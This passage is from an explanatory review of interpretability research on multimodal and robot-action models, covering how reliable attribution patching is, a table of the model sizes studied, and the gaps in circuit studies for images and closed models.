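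Wulff and Cangelosi also tested attribution patching, the approximation that many circuit studies use to choose components. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the measured effects in GR00T, but only 0.089 in π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, some estimates were near zero or slightly positive while the measured effects were clearly negative. This failure doesn't directly apply to the circuits of Nikankin and colleagues, who averaged several gradients where Wulff and Cangelosi used one. But an approximation that works in one architecture still needs to be checked in another.

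### Which models and sizes the evidence covers

The evidence is broadest for methods that need no additional training, such as lenses and attention knockout. Methods that break a model into features or circuits have been tested on fewer and smaller models.

| Evidence | Main models | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout and lenses | LLaVA, Qwen, InternVL | Up to 76 billion |
| Backbone SAEs trained on images and text | LLaVA-NeXT, Chameleon | 7 to 8 billion |
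| Circuits of heads and neurons | Qwen2-VL, Pixtral, Gemma 3 | 7 to 12 billion |
| Transcoder circuits | Gemma 3 | 4 billion |
| The narrow gate | Chameleon, Emu3 | 7 to 34 billion |
| Robot actions | OpenVLA, π0.5, GR00T and others | 450 million to 7 billion |

Some results have held across model sizes. Salazar and colleagues traced similar routes in all three sizes of Qwen3-VL, and Serra and colleagues found the same gate in Chameleon-34B as in the 7-billion-parameter version. LatentLens, however, did much worse on two models above 30 billion parameters than on a smaller Molmo model. These models differ in training as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are harder to read.

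The circuit studies leave a much larger gap. Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders as well as SAEs for larger versions of Gemma 3, but these were trained only on text, so it's uncertain how well they apply to images. Outside researchers usually can't run any of these methods on closed models, because the methods require access to the activations. Anthropic found its Golden Gate Bridge feature in a closed model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but the feature doesn't show how the information in a photograph reached the model's answers, or whether later Claude models work the same way.
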